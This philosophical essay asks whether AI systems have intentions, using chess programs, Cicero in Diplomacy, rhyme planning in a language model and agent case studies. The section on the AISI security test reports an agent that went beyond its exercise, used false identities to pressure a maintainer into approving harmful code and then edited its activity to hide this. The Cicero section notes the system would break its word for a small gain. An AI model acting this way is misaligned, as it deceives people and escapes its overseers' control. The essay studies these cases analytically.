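A chess program considers its possible moves, the replies to each, its own next moves and so on, then picks the move that works out best against strong replies. After the opponent moves, it searches again. If it has been preparing an attack on the king and finds a slightly better move on the other side of the board, it abandons the attack at once. It predicts strategically without being committed to a plan, although, like the poker programs, it assumes the same strong opponent whoever is playing. For anyone who accepts Bratman's account, this example is enough to establish the argument's conclusion.

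Cicero is a harder case because its designers gave it states they called "intents". It plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate privately in pairs and then all move at once. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports that Cicero's average score over 40 online games was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its human opponents, who did not know they were playing against an AI system.

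An intent is a set of planned moves for Cicero and for the player it is writing to. A planning module predicts what every player will do and chooses Cicero's best response. A language model then writes a message that fits the planned moves. Experts judged 93% of these messages consistent with Cicero's plan, compared with 83% when the language model was given the state of the game but no intents.

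The predictions assume that each player $i$ chooses a policy $\pi_i$ that maximises

$$U_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) = u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i)$$

Here $u_i$ is the player's expected success given the others' policies $\pi_{-i}$, and $\tau_i$ is what people typically do in that position after that conversation. The last term is a penalty for departing from typical behaviour, and $\lambda$ sets its size. Cicero therefore models people as trying to win while staying close to how people typically play. It also allows for what they don't know. It predicts an enemy's moves using only its own conversation with that enemy, so the prediction doesn't depend on the enemy having heard about an attack Cicero is arranging with another player.

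Cicero's intents guide what it writes, as a person's intentions would, but they don't last. Cicero recomputes them every time it sends or receives a message, and plays the latest one when the turn ends. In one published example, it asks England to call off a fight. If England agrees, Cicero plans to withdraw its fleet, and if England refuses, it plans to attack. A sensible person would also change plans after England's reply, but their existing plan would normally influence the next decision, whereas Cicero's has hardly any effect.

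Cicero's earlier intention influences its move only through the conversation, because Cicero gives a small bonus to moves that fit what the players have said. If the conversation makes one move a hundred times as likely as another, their bonuses differ by $0.003 \times \ln 100 \approx 0.014$ on the scale Cicero uses to value its prospects. If that scale runs from 0 to 1, as the scores do, Cicero would break its word for a gain of about 1.4 percentage points. Bakhtin and colleagues add that Cicero doesn't model how its messages affect a relationship over the rest of the game.

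### A rhyme chosen in advance

Writing poetry can require planning even when there is no opponent. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" (patterns of activity they had linked to those words) were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line.

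When researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" instead and changed the words leading up to it. When they injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. The later paper *What's the Plan?* also used steering to change rhymes, with simpler methods and in many models.

The rhyme word that the model chooses in advance gives it a goal and shapes the words leading up to it, which are two of the things Bratman expects of an intention. But the choice governs only one line, and these experiments don't show whether the model keeps to it when something interferes. Researchers could test this by forcing an awkward word into the middle of the line and checking whether the model still ends the line with "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their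 method missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. The model isn't predicting anyone's response when it plans a rhyme, so something like a brief commitment can occur without strategic prediction.

### An agent with a plan in a file

Suppose a landlord asks an AI agent to have a boiler replaced by 1 November. The agent writes a plan in a file and reads it before every step. It asks for quotations, turns down a plumber who is free only on the day it has booked an electrician, and finds another firm when the first stops answering. The written plan then fills most of the roles that Bratman assigns to an intention.

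*AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that language agents can have beliefs and desires on a wide range of theories. These agents store English sentences that function much as beliefs and desires do in everyday psychology, so their language of thought is English. The paper grants that psychofunctionalists, who define mental states by what scientists discover about how the mind works, may disagree because these agents are built so differently from people.

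If someone changed "boiler" to "bathtub" in the file, the agent might start pricing bathtubs. This would not necessarily show that the language model has no intentions and merely follows whatever text it is given. People with poor memories rely on diaries, and a forged entry could send them to the wrong address. Testing when the agent reconsiders would be more informative. If it has a commitment, it should usually ignore a trivially better plan that turns up halfway through, but it should stop if the landlord sells the flat.

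### False identities in a security test

The *Incident Report* published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in August 2026 describes an agent that tried to use real people to achieve its aim. AISI gave several models internet access for a cybersecurity exercise and turned off some of their safety filters. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the exercise, 17 of them by Anthropic's model Mythos 5. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, then created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The attempt failed, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

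This agent kept to an intermediate aim, getting this code into this project, through a public challenge, and even considered adopting a new identity to continue. That is better evidence of commitment than persistence alone, since a chess program also searches for another way to win when one fails.

AISI describes the deception as a by-product of pursuing the task, which is true in that nobody had told the agent to deceive. But the deception was a means of winning approval, whereas the damage to Alice's car was a side effect. The false identities could help only if the maintainer took them for real people. The agent would presumably not have used them if approval had been certain without them, so by the causal definition it intended him to be misled.

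What the agent intended also depends on what it believed. Ward and colleagues discuss Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. On the way, he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis caused the death he wanted, but he didn't intend to cause it that way. AISI can't yet say when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional scenario. If it believed the maintainer was part of the exercise, it intended to deceive him but not to deceive a real person. It might then have been playing a hacker, as the role-play view would suggest, though the maintainer would have received the same messages either way.

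### What each account implies

| Case | Predicts strategically? | Bratman's commitment | Causal definition | Davidson | Searle | Dennett |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | Yes | No | Intends | No | No | Intends |
| Cicero | Yes | Hardly any | Intends | Probably not | No | Intends |
| Rhyming model | No | Partly, for one line | Not tested | Open | No | Intends to rhyme |
| Agent with a plan in a file | If the task calls for it | Mostly | Probably intends | Open | No | Intends |
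| Agent in the AISI test | Probably | Probably | Probably intends | Open | No | Intends |

Davidson's view leaves a case open when the answer depends on whether the underlying language model has the concept of a false belief. Searle's and Dennett's views each give answers that hardly vary from case to case, so accepting either one settles these cases before anyone examines the systems closely.

The argument from the chess program succeeds on Bratman's, Davidson's and Searle's accounts of intention. On the other two accounts, the program intends to win, so the third premise is false. Both sides can agree about everything the program computes and does, so for chess the disagreement is largely about the word "intention". Whether a system has intentions matters more in practice when it acts over days. If the agent decides afresh at each step, its supervisor has to predict it by working out which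 action looks best to the agent now. If the agent has commitments, the supervisor can also predict it from the plan it has already made, and may be able to stop it by changing that plan.

### Attributing intentions without having them

Whether an AI system without intentions could attribute intentions to people depends partly on how attribution works. According to theory-theory, people understand one another by applying a body of knowledge about how beliefs, desires and intentions lead to action. Applying this knowledge doesn't require having those mental states, just as a vet can predict the course of distemper without having had it. On this account, a system with no intentions could still attribute them to people.

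In simulation theory, which Robert Gordon and Jane Heal proposed in 1986, attributing mental states to others depends more on the observer's own mind. To guess whether a man who is late will take a taxi, an observer imagines being late herself, uses her own decision-making to settle what she would do, and attributes that decision to him. This seems to require the right kind of decision-making, which a system that had never formed an intention would lack.

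Language models may have a way around this. Pretraining trains them to continue text by many different people, so a model can continue the late man's deliberations and use the decision he reaches as its forecast. If the role-play view is right, the model has simulated an intention without having one. A simulation theorist could object that this isn't simulation in the relevant sense, because the model hasn't reused a decision-making process of its own. If so, the model is using a third way to predict intentions, and simulation theory, even if it is true of people, doesn't show that a machine needs intentions to attribute them to others.

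Researchers could test whether a model reuses its own decision-making to predict what others will do. When people predict someone's choice by imagining themselves in that person's place, their own preferences tend to bias the prediction. Researchers could look for the same bias by training a model to choose trains over planes when booking its user's travel, then asking it what various strangers would choose. If its predictions shifted towards trains while its estimates of how often people in general take trains stayed the same, it would probably be using its own dispositions to predict the strangers' choices.

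Davidson's view reverses the dependence by making the ability to attribute beliefs a condition for having intentions. Combined with a strict simulation theory, it implies that neither can come first. A child might develop both together gradually. A language model would have to do the same, so it could not learn to attribute intentions to people before forming its own.
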